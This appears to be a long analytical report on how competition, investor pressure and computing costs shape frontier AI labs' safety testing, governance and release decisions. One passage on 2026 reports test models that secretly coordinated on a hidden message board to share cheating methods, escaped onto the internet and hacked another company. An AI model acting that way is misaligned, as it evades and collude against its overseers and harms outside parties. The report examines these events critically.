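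Anthropic came under the same pressure a few weeks later and responded differently. In mid-February 2025, when the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only days away and the company was closing a multibillion-dollar investment round, senior members of its safety team warned that the model might help someone create a biological weapon. Some of the testers were at a security conference in California, where they began testing in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. They offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to keep the release on schedule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg Businessweek that he refused: "If you do that, you will not do a good job."

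The testing took almost a week. The team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition.

Anthropic's testers were ready to rush without being ordered to, because they already felt responsible for meeting the release date. Amodei overruled them in favor of more time, so the restraint held. However, the account comes largely from Amodei, the delay was short and the result was reassuring. A bad result would have tested the company's restraint more severely, because its policy would then have required stronger safeguards, a deliberately weakened model or no release at all.

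### From months to days at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). GPT-4 had been tested for about six months, while testers of the new o3 model had days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one tester called the approach "reckless" and argued that OpenAI should be growing more cautious as its models became more powerful. The sources attributed the rush to competition from Google, Meta and xAI.

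Some of their complaints were about the tests themselves. A thorough test for dangerous knowledge may involve fine-tuning the model, or training it further on specialized data, to see what a determined user could get out of it. OpenAI had committed to such tests but ran them only on older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Testers also often worked on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model, rather than on the version the public would get. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

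OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated testing had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. When the AI publication Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to a new version of the Preparedness Framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, that version combined automated tests with in-depth reviews so that testing could keep pace with more frequent releases.

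Companies can run their final safety tests on the same version they release. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that xAI told the institute it had done this, although xAI did not name the outside testers.

### Is faster testing weaker testing?

OpenAI's defense is plausible for some tests, where the faster method is also the better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. People who hold 1,000 test conversations over several weeks have a 90% chance of missing the fault. A program that runs 50,000 conversations overnight has less than a 1% chance of missing it, provided it can recognize dangerous advice.

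Automation helps less when testers do not yet know what to look for. An expert who notices something odd may need to design a new experiment, run it, fix its mistakes and run it again. Hiring ten times as many people does not make this ten times faster, because each step depends on the last. Outside testers with only a few days tend to fall back on standard tests they prepared in advance.

The published figures do not establish whether OpenAI's testing became weaker, because they measure different things. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that companies and outside groups have documented. The longest among recent models was for GPT-5. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, received access on July 10, 2025, four weeks before the launch, and spent three of those weeks actively testing. That is close to the minimum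 of 20 business days that is considered appropriate for most risks under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Model | Launch | Reported time | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | Testing as a whole | The Decoder |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week | Tests for catastrophic risks | Sun Journal |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Almost a week | One extra check on biological weapons | Bloomberg Businessweek |
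| o3 | April 2025 | Days | Time that some testers received | The Decoder |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks | One outside group's access | miclchen |

The length of a safety test is a poor measure of how rushed it was. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each involved about a week of work, but OpenAI's testers had to fit a whole program into that week, while Anthropic's had one question to answer and more time than they had asked for.

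The most direct way to tell whether faster testing is more efficient or just less thorough would be to run the old and new procedures on the same model and compare what they find. A company could also plant known faults in a model, say 20 of them. If the old procedure finds 16 in three months and the new one finds the same 16 in a week, the company has become more efficient. If the new one finds only 10, it has traded safety for speed. Neither OpenAI's critics nor its defenders had such a comparison.

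The best available evidence of whether efficiency or competitive pressure shortened testing is what else changed. If a company stops fine-tuning its newest models as part of testing, the tests cover less, however fast the remaining ones run. It also matters whether a bad result could still change the launch, as it could under the GPT-4o fallback plan, and whether decision-makers have time to read the results. Real efficiency gains should persist when competition eases. If testing periods shrink whenever a rival launches and lengthen again afterward, pressure is the more likely cause. Comparing o3 with GPT-5 cannot settle the question because the figures describe different testers.

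The April 2025 reports show that several people involved had much less time for testing than before and considered it inadequate. They give good reason to suspect that safety restraint eroded, particularly for fine-tuning, but they do not show how many dangers the shorter tests missed.

### Late and missing system cards

Two AI models launched in the spring of 2025 without the document outsiders would need to judge their safety testing. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25 and published a model card 22 days later, on April 16. Google said it had tested the model for safety and would publish the document when the model became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model and did not need a separate one.

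Google and OpenAI had both promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish reports on significant new models. Google said the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro could wait because the model was "experimental," and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it was "not frontier." OpenAI's argument is stronger, because a model that adds few new abilities may add few new dangers. People could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a fault in an experimental product can still harm them.

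A company that releases a model without a system card may still have run all its tests, but customers and researchers have to take its word for that during the first weeks of use, when a rushed test would matter most. Neither company blamed a rival for the gap, so competition is a plausible but undocumented explanation.

### OpenAI's "code red"

At the start of December 2025, three years after Pichai's "code red," Altman declared one at OpenAI. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18 to strong reviews, and Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and delay several other projects. Fortune (2025) reported that in his memo he promised to release a new reasoning model the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

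Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red "helps with the release" of GPT-5.2 but was not the reason the model came out that week (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Selected business customers had been trying the model for several weeks, so it must have existed before the code red. Simo also said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

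The early customer access supports Simo's claim that OpenAI did not rush to build the model. It is weaker evidence about safety, because companies such as Zoom and Shopify were testing how well GPT-5.2 did their work, not whether it could help a criminal. OpenAI's code red shows that competition alarmed the company, but there is no report of overruled reviewers, lower thresholds or a compressed safety test, as there was at Google in 2023 after its own code red.

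### Testing in 2026

Complaints about short testing periods continued into 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers had days rather than weeks to study a model before release. More thorough tests of hacking ability had also become very expensive. Researchers often had to share a single connection to a model with a usage limit, so they could reach the limit before the testing period ended.

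That summer, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, a group of models set up a hidden message board to share ways of cheating and eventually broke out onto the internet. Staff did not notice for weeks. Two days after staff cleaned up the system, the models escaped again, and OpenAI shut them down only after they had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who had backed Altman's removal in 2023, argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) that this and similar incidents at Anthropic happened because both companies were in too much of a hurry to work carefully.

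Other experts quoted in the article said basic precautions could have helped, such as closer monitoring and test systems with no internet connection. The lack of such precautions is consistent with haste but does not prove it. Anthropic said its three incidents happened because a contractor, Irregular, had misconfigured the test environment, and Meta described the same kind of error. A longer test in an equally insecure environment would have given the models more time to escape.

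OpenAI then slowed down. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. It delayed the release and introduced isolated test environments and stricter monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had made their training environment more secure, and restarted the main run on August 28. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the warning. By then it had confirmed that the model met its threshold for critical hacking abilities and had strengthened the protections against misuse, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

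This was a real restraint on a valuable product, but OpenAI was under other pressures besides competition. Its models had just attacked another company, and 15 state attorneys general had told it that it might have broken the law. Anthropic also showed restraint that summer. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, and one of its executives called the launch "deliberately more conservative." It also suspended cybersecurity testing after its own incidents.

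*OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI went further in late September and abandoned a launch. Yet some employees doubted that such caution would last. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that more than two dozen sources warned in November that the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast. Staff also accused management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). The models they feared most were still unreleased, so they were warning about what executives might do under pressure, not about a safeguard that had already failed.

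## How do investors and boards make restraint costly?

The executives who set launch dates need investors' money to train the next model, and they answer to a board that can replace them. Investors can therefore affect how cautious a company is without knowing anything about its safety tests. A delay may put the company's funding at risk, or the people most likely to order a delay may lose the power to do so.

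### The levers

Directors hire and fire the chief executive, so an investor with a board seat has a say in that choice. Shareholders with enough votes can elect the directors. Some founders of AI companies have kept most of this formal power from investors, who must rely on other means of influence.

One way investors make restraint costly is by paying in stages. Quartz (2026) reports that Microsoft gave OpenAI $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, and could review the company's progress before each payment. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, some of it dependent on milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

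Such conditions can change a release decision even if no rival has moved and the investor never mentions safety. In the invented example used earlier, a company without a close rival chose to wait six weeks because waiting cost $120 million and prevented $200 million of expected harm. Now suppose an investor owes the company $1 billion if the model launches by a deadline it would miss by waiting, and the company sees a 10% chance that the investor will refuse an extension. Waiting then costs another $100 million on average, for a total of $220 million, so the company releases the model without waiting.

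Share sales can lead employees to side with investors. Staff at a private company usually can't sell their shares freely, so they wait for the company to arrange a sale to outside investors. Anything that scares off those buyers costs employees money. The sums can be enormous. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated in May 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

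An investor can also threaten to fund a rival or hire the company's staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors faced several of these pressures within five days.

### Five days in November 2023

At the time, investors had no vote on who ran OpenAI. The nonprofit's board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; Sutskever, then chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Microsoft had invested $13 billion without getting a seat.

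Sutskever later testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with him. The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. Many of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that was bad for developing AI safely, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

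On Friday, November 17, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted unanimously to fire Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning and never got a clear explanation, according to The Next Web. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft almost immediately prepared a plan to hire OpenAI's top executives and much of its staff.

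Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his firing put the deal in doubt.

Sutskever testified that the directors also held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival, about merging the companies and having Anthropic take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea but said the other directors were much more supportive. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

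On Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Late that night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), he also said that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI.

By Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the board resigned. Nearly all of the 770 staff eventually signed, including Sutskever. *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023) reports that Nadella called for changes in how OpenAI was governed and complained that "surprises are bad."

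Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Meyer (2023) reported in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Toner and McCauley left the board. Sutskever also left, so three of the four people who had voted to fire Altman lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, alongside two new directors, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. The share sale went ahead a few months later.

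Sutskever said at trial that he had changed his mind because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and he called his reversal "a Hail Mary." He had testified earlier that he was not worried about losing his own equity. He also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would not survive without Altman and that its destruction would go against the mission. By his account, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

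Microsoft's offer weakened that position. If the staff had carried out their threat and OpenAI had collapsed, Altman and most of its researchers could have continued together at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit board's control. Removing Altman would then not have given the directors a slower, more careful OpenAI.

The directors also made mistakes unrelated to investors, and never gave the staff a full explanation. Sutskever said they rushed the process because they were inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Loyalty to Altman and anger at an unexplained decision might have produced many of the signatures even without a share sale. The public evidence can't separate these motives, but the job offer made it much safer to act on any of them.

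### Why the board fired Altman

The crisis began as a dispute over honesty and trust, not over releasing a model. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner said no single event had caused the firing. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, his candor, and his resistance to board oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News.

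Safety did appear among the complaints. In one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting a colleague's opinion about the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that reviewed models before release. The episode involved GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model. Under questioning, Sutskever said that he had heard the story from Murati and did not know whether the panel had reviewed the model. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by OpenAI's new board, later concluded that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new directors had an interest in that finding, but it matches Toner's testimony.

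The case is therefore not a documented example of a company weakening a safety test or release rule. But directors who cared about safety, and might have enforced such rules later, lost their seats. The dispute about candor also matters for safety because a board that can't trust what executives tell it can't judge whether a model is ready.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks OpenAI's directors left safety worse off by trying to protect it. In a paper described in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and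 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had wanted to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

In both cases, directors could make a decision that cost investors a great deal, but could not make it last. Fried and Reiter found only three companies, these two and Anthropic, that had ever given such powers to guardians of a mission, so the pattern is based on very few examples.

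### Choosing directors without a seat

The rebuilt OpenAI board had no seats for Microsoft or other investors, according to *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals* (Meyer, 2023). Microsoft took a non-voting observer seat but gave it up in July 2024, while regulators were examining its ties to OpenAI. Board seats alone would suggest that Microsoft had little influence.

Trial exhibits, however, show that Nadella and other Microsoft executives exchanged texts with Altman about possible directors in the days around his return. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, responded to the suggestion of Diane Greene, who once ran Google's cloud business, with a "strong, strong no," GeekWire reported. Nadella also opposed Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and testified that he objected to both because of their ties to competitors, according to GeekWire. Nadella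 suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

Nadella said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. Microsoft was a defendant in the case, so he had reason to play down its influence. Even by his account, competition directly affected who was acceptable to oversee OpenAI. But the reported objections concerned business rivals, and they don't suggest that Microsoft screened candidates for their views on safety.

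### From capped profits to ordinary shares

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest backers. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap was meant to let investors get very rich without owning the whole value of a technology that might transform the economy.

A cap on returns can encourage restraint, because an investor who has already earned the maximum gains nothing from a faster launch. It has little effect while profits are far below the limit. In a January 2023 memo shown at the trial, Microsoft projected a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment, or about seven times as much. The terms also allowed that figure to rise by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it in four years. Nadella said Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion in total revenue through the relationship.

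Investors later made some of their funding conditional on OpenAI restructuring. In October 2024 they put in $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. The Japanese investment group SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion in 2025, and said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI could still refuse, but it might lose as much as $20 billion of that round.

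In May 2025, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It did so after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states and whom OpenAI needed to satisfy. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation that October, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

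OpenAI's restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. Microsoft's original agreements had excluded technology developed after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work), but it gained rights to that technology as well. Microsoft estimated that its stake was worth roughly $135 billion, according to People Matters.

The attorneys general obtained conditions in return for not opposing the change. Directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety questions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

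In principle, these conditions protect a cautious decision better than the 2023 structure did, because state officials can now object if investors push to remove the safeguards. But Fried argued that the new directors are no more constrained than the old ones, and that Altman selected the current board. Fried also thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement if the structure hurt its valuation in a stock market listing.

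Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. Fried considered this change less important than the committee's veto. The wording is easier to notice, but it does not stop a launch by itself.

### What Anthropic's structure protects against

Anthropic designed its defenses against investor pressure before it had to use them. It is a public benefit corporation, and since 2023 it has had a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. For its initial public offering in November 2026, it added a special share for its founders. The share was partly meant to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

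Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
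| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

A public shareholder who wants Anthropic to cut its safety spending can sell the stock or complain, but can't vote the directors out. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the company's warning that holders of Class A shares generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote."

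The founders keep their voting power even after giving away 98% of their shares, and new stock can't dilute it. That power ends if fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. A disagreement among the founders over a costly safety pause could therefore let public shareholders decide the outcome.

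The trust is independent of investors, but it may not withstand the founders' opposition. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Under the earlier arrangement that Fried and Reiter studied, a large enough majority of investors could dissolve the trust. Fried thought this threat made the arrangement workable, because trustees would back off before investors removed them. Backing off in this way would seriously limit the trust's ability to impose an unpopular delay.

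Anthropic intended the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. In October 2026 four of the five seats were filled: Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz considered the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such trustees may be well placed to notice mismanagement but reliant on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

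Voting control does not protect the founders from a fall in the share price. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, so a $10 drop costs each founder about $2.4 billion on paper. All have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but a lower price would also mean less money for the causes they support. Employees who own shares also lose money, and may become less willing to stay.

A fall in Anthropic's share price does not reduce the money it has already raised. The offering and a simultaneous private sale brought in an estimated $117 billion after costs, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). When the shares briefly fell back almost to their $83 offer price, investors were trading with one another, so the company's cash was unaffected. Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand when it filed, by Mowshowitz's count. It can therefore survive a bad month on the stock market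 more easily than a private company that needs another round of funding within weeks.

A lower share price would also make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise capital. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, it could raise $50 billion by selling new shares worth about 3.3% of the company. If investors reacted to a long safety delay by valuing it at $1 trillion, raising the same amount would require selling about 5%. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that some investors might discount the stock simply because the company has legal duties other than making money.

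Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers or lenders. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock around the listing, which reduced the further financing it had agreed to provide from $20 billion to $10 billion, still subject to conditions. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to help finance it and bought about $1 billion of stock. These relationships give the investors influence even if their shares carry no votes.

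Anthropic's founders control the votes, but they have not been willing to slow down alone. In November 2026, some employees asked whether the company should stop training better frontier models even if rivals continued. Dario Amodei rejected the idea and said the company could pace itself "without shooting itself in the foot," in the words of a New York Times essay quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Public shareholders had no power to force that answer, which came from the founders' own judgment about competition.

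### OpenAI postpones its listing

At the start of 2026, OpenAI was reportedly hurrying to list its shares before Anthropic did (Nolan, 2026, *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*). In an interview published on September 12, Altman ruled out a listing that year, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety," it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

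The explanation is plausible. OpenAI's models had recently escaped from their tests and hacked another company, and OpenAI had delayed Astra. A company that expects to halt training again may prefer not to explain each halt to the stock market. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the news came out the same day the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed slower development.

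But OpenAI had been leaning toward a delay since at least June, for financial reasons. People involved in the discussions told the New York Times that Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, compared with $730 billion in the last private round. The Decoder, which summarized the report, judged that this demand was probably the main reason for the delay. His advisers said he could either wait until 2027 or accept a lower price. He called a lower price a "non-starter," Techzine reported. Technology stocks were also volatile. SpaceX's shares had jumped and then tumbled after its record offering, which Ma described as a top consideration at the time.

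Anthropic was also growing faster while OpenAI was still using up cash, so investors comparing the two might have offered OpenAI less. Altman had also said in December 2025 that he was "0%" excited about running a public company, according to Fortune (2025).

Altman had begun to give his public reasons before September. In a message to staff reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*, he suggested that progress on self-improving AI might make it better for OpenAI to stay private for a while. Safety concerns may have turned a likely delay into a firm one, but the June reports make it hard to believe they were the only cause.

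Postponing OpenAI's listing cost investors money. When news of the likely delay broke in June, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, fell 13% in a day. The cost to OpenAI was smaller because it could still raise private money, and by November it was reportedly doing so at a valuation above Altman's target. The delay was not itself a safety restraint, though, since OpenAI could have used the extra time to build models faster.

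In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the critic Dave Karpf wrote that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public" despite warning of serious danger. The listing may have tied Anthropic more closely to its share price, but it also gave the company a large cash reserve. That reserve could make Anthropic more cautious if the founders use it to survive a delay rather than to build the next model sooner.

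### Do investors ask for specific safety cuts?

The documented investor demands on OpenAI concern who runs the company, how investors share in its profits and what legal form it takes. No reported testimony from the Musk trial describes an investor telling OpenAI to skip a test, lower a safety threshold or release a particular model. But Microsoft had a contractual right to take part in "major decisions" that affected how it sold OpenAI's technology, and those decisions could in principle have included a launch.

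The trial was unlikely to reveal such demands. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission and Microsoft of helping it do so. The jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, and did not have to decide whether any model had been tested properly. An investor could also make such a demand in a phone call that left no record.

Still, investors may seldom need to ask a company to weaken a safety test. After November 2023, OpenAI's backers had good reason to expect that Altman would keep releasing products. A written request could only embarrass them, and it would be damaging evidence in court if the product later hurt someone.

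## How does the need for revenue to pay for computing affect safety decisions?

Frontier companies have to pay the suppliers of their chips and data centers as well as answer to investors. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. Bills of that size give a company reasons to launch on time and to keep its chips for products. They can also lead it to accept money or customers it would rather refuse.

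### How revenue and computing feed each other

A better model attracts new customers, and existing ones use it more. Their payments help fund the computing that trains the next model. Investors supply much of the remaining money, and they put in more when revenue is growing. Because computing is expensive at short notice, AI companies sign contracts for chips and data centers years ahead. They then need each new model to earn enough to meet those commitments.

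OpenAI's revenue grew quickly in 2026 and then reportedly stalled. The company launched GPT-6 in September to a warm reception, and its third-quarter revenue rose by nearly 50%, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. At that point, OpenAI expected a run rate (recent revenue projected over twelve months) of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reported that the run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below plan. OpenAI also cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

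Insiders partly attribute the two months of flat revenue to GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked. The model can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI released it on November 17, near the end of that period.

OpenAI is private, so most of its figures come from leaks. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. Anthropic's figures come from summaries of its amended stock market filing in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

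| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, latest reported quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Reported funds | $130 billion | $146.6 billion, including a credit line |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | More than $665 billion | About $895 billion |

Each company has promised its suppliers about 13 years of revenue at the current rate. But Anthropic's payments are spread over roughly two decades and average $45 billion a year. It was already spending on computing at an annual rate of $39 billion in the third quarter, so it can meet the commitments if its revenue holds up. Some commitments are also easier to end than others. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital.

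OpenAI is further from covering its costs. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. If it can spend all of the $130 billion, the money would last about three years without new investment. OpenAI can therefore survive releasing a model late, but it would have more trouble persuading investors to fund its expansion.

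Anthropic also wants to use AI to speed up its own research. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that this is the company's core business plan and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Yet Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, which would bring extra safety rules. Its policy therefore calls for caution in the same work that the company considers most important for staying competitive.

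### What a month's delay would cost Anthropic

Anthropic doesn't publish revenue by model, so any estimate of the cost of delay depends on assumptions. Its average monthly revenue rose from $3.85 billion in the second quarter to $5.65 billion in the third, an increase of $1.8 billion. Suppose that:

- a new model would raise monthly revenue by the same $1.8 billion
- existing models would keep earning what they earn now
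- a delay would postpone the extra revenue by a month without making it last any longer at the other end
- Anthropic would pay for the same computing either way

A month's delay would then cost $1.8 billion, or about $410 million a week. That figure excludes the monthly computing bill of $3.3 billion, because Anthropic would owe it either way.

The first two assumptions matter most. If only half of the growth depended on the new model, the delay would cost $0.9 billion. If customers who provide 5% of current revenue switched to a rival for six months, the original estimate would rise by $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion.

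OpenAI's difficulties suggest that the estimate is of the right order of magnitude. Its annual run rate of $50 billion is 20% below plan, so the plan was about $62.5 billion and the shortfall is about $1 billion a month.

Anthropic could afford these large sums. The central estimate of $1.8 billion is 1.2% of its available funds and 0.12% of the $1.5 trillion at which the stock market offering valued the company. By the rule for release decisions given earlier, a month of testing would be worth its cost if it lowered by 0.12 percentage points the chance of a disaster that destroyed the company, even without counting any harm to outsiders.

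The calculation covers one delay to one launch. If Anthropic delayed four models a year by a month each, it would lose $7.2 billion and might also fall behind the frontier. Executives may doubt that another month of testing would reduce the risk at all, in which case any cost would seem too high to them. Delaying training, unlike delaying the launch of a finished model, would also delay later models.

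### Safety research and products need the same chips

A chip running a safety experiment can't serve a paying customer at the same time, which makes safety research expensive when chips are scarce. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. It named this spending and $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations as main reasons its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. A company paying such prices has a strong reason to move chips from research to products.

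OpenAI had tried to shield some safety research from this pressure by promising 20% of its computing in July 2023 to its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said company leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total allocation never came close to 20%.

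Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities for quite some time" (OODA Loop) and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The company did not immediately respond when reporters asked about the missing chips, according to Quartz. By then it had dissolved the team and moved its work into wider research efforts (Goldman, 2024).

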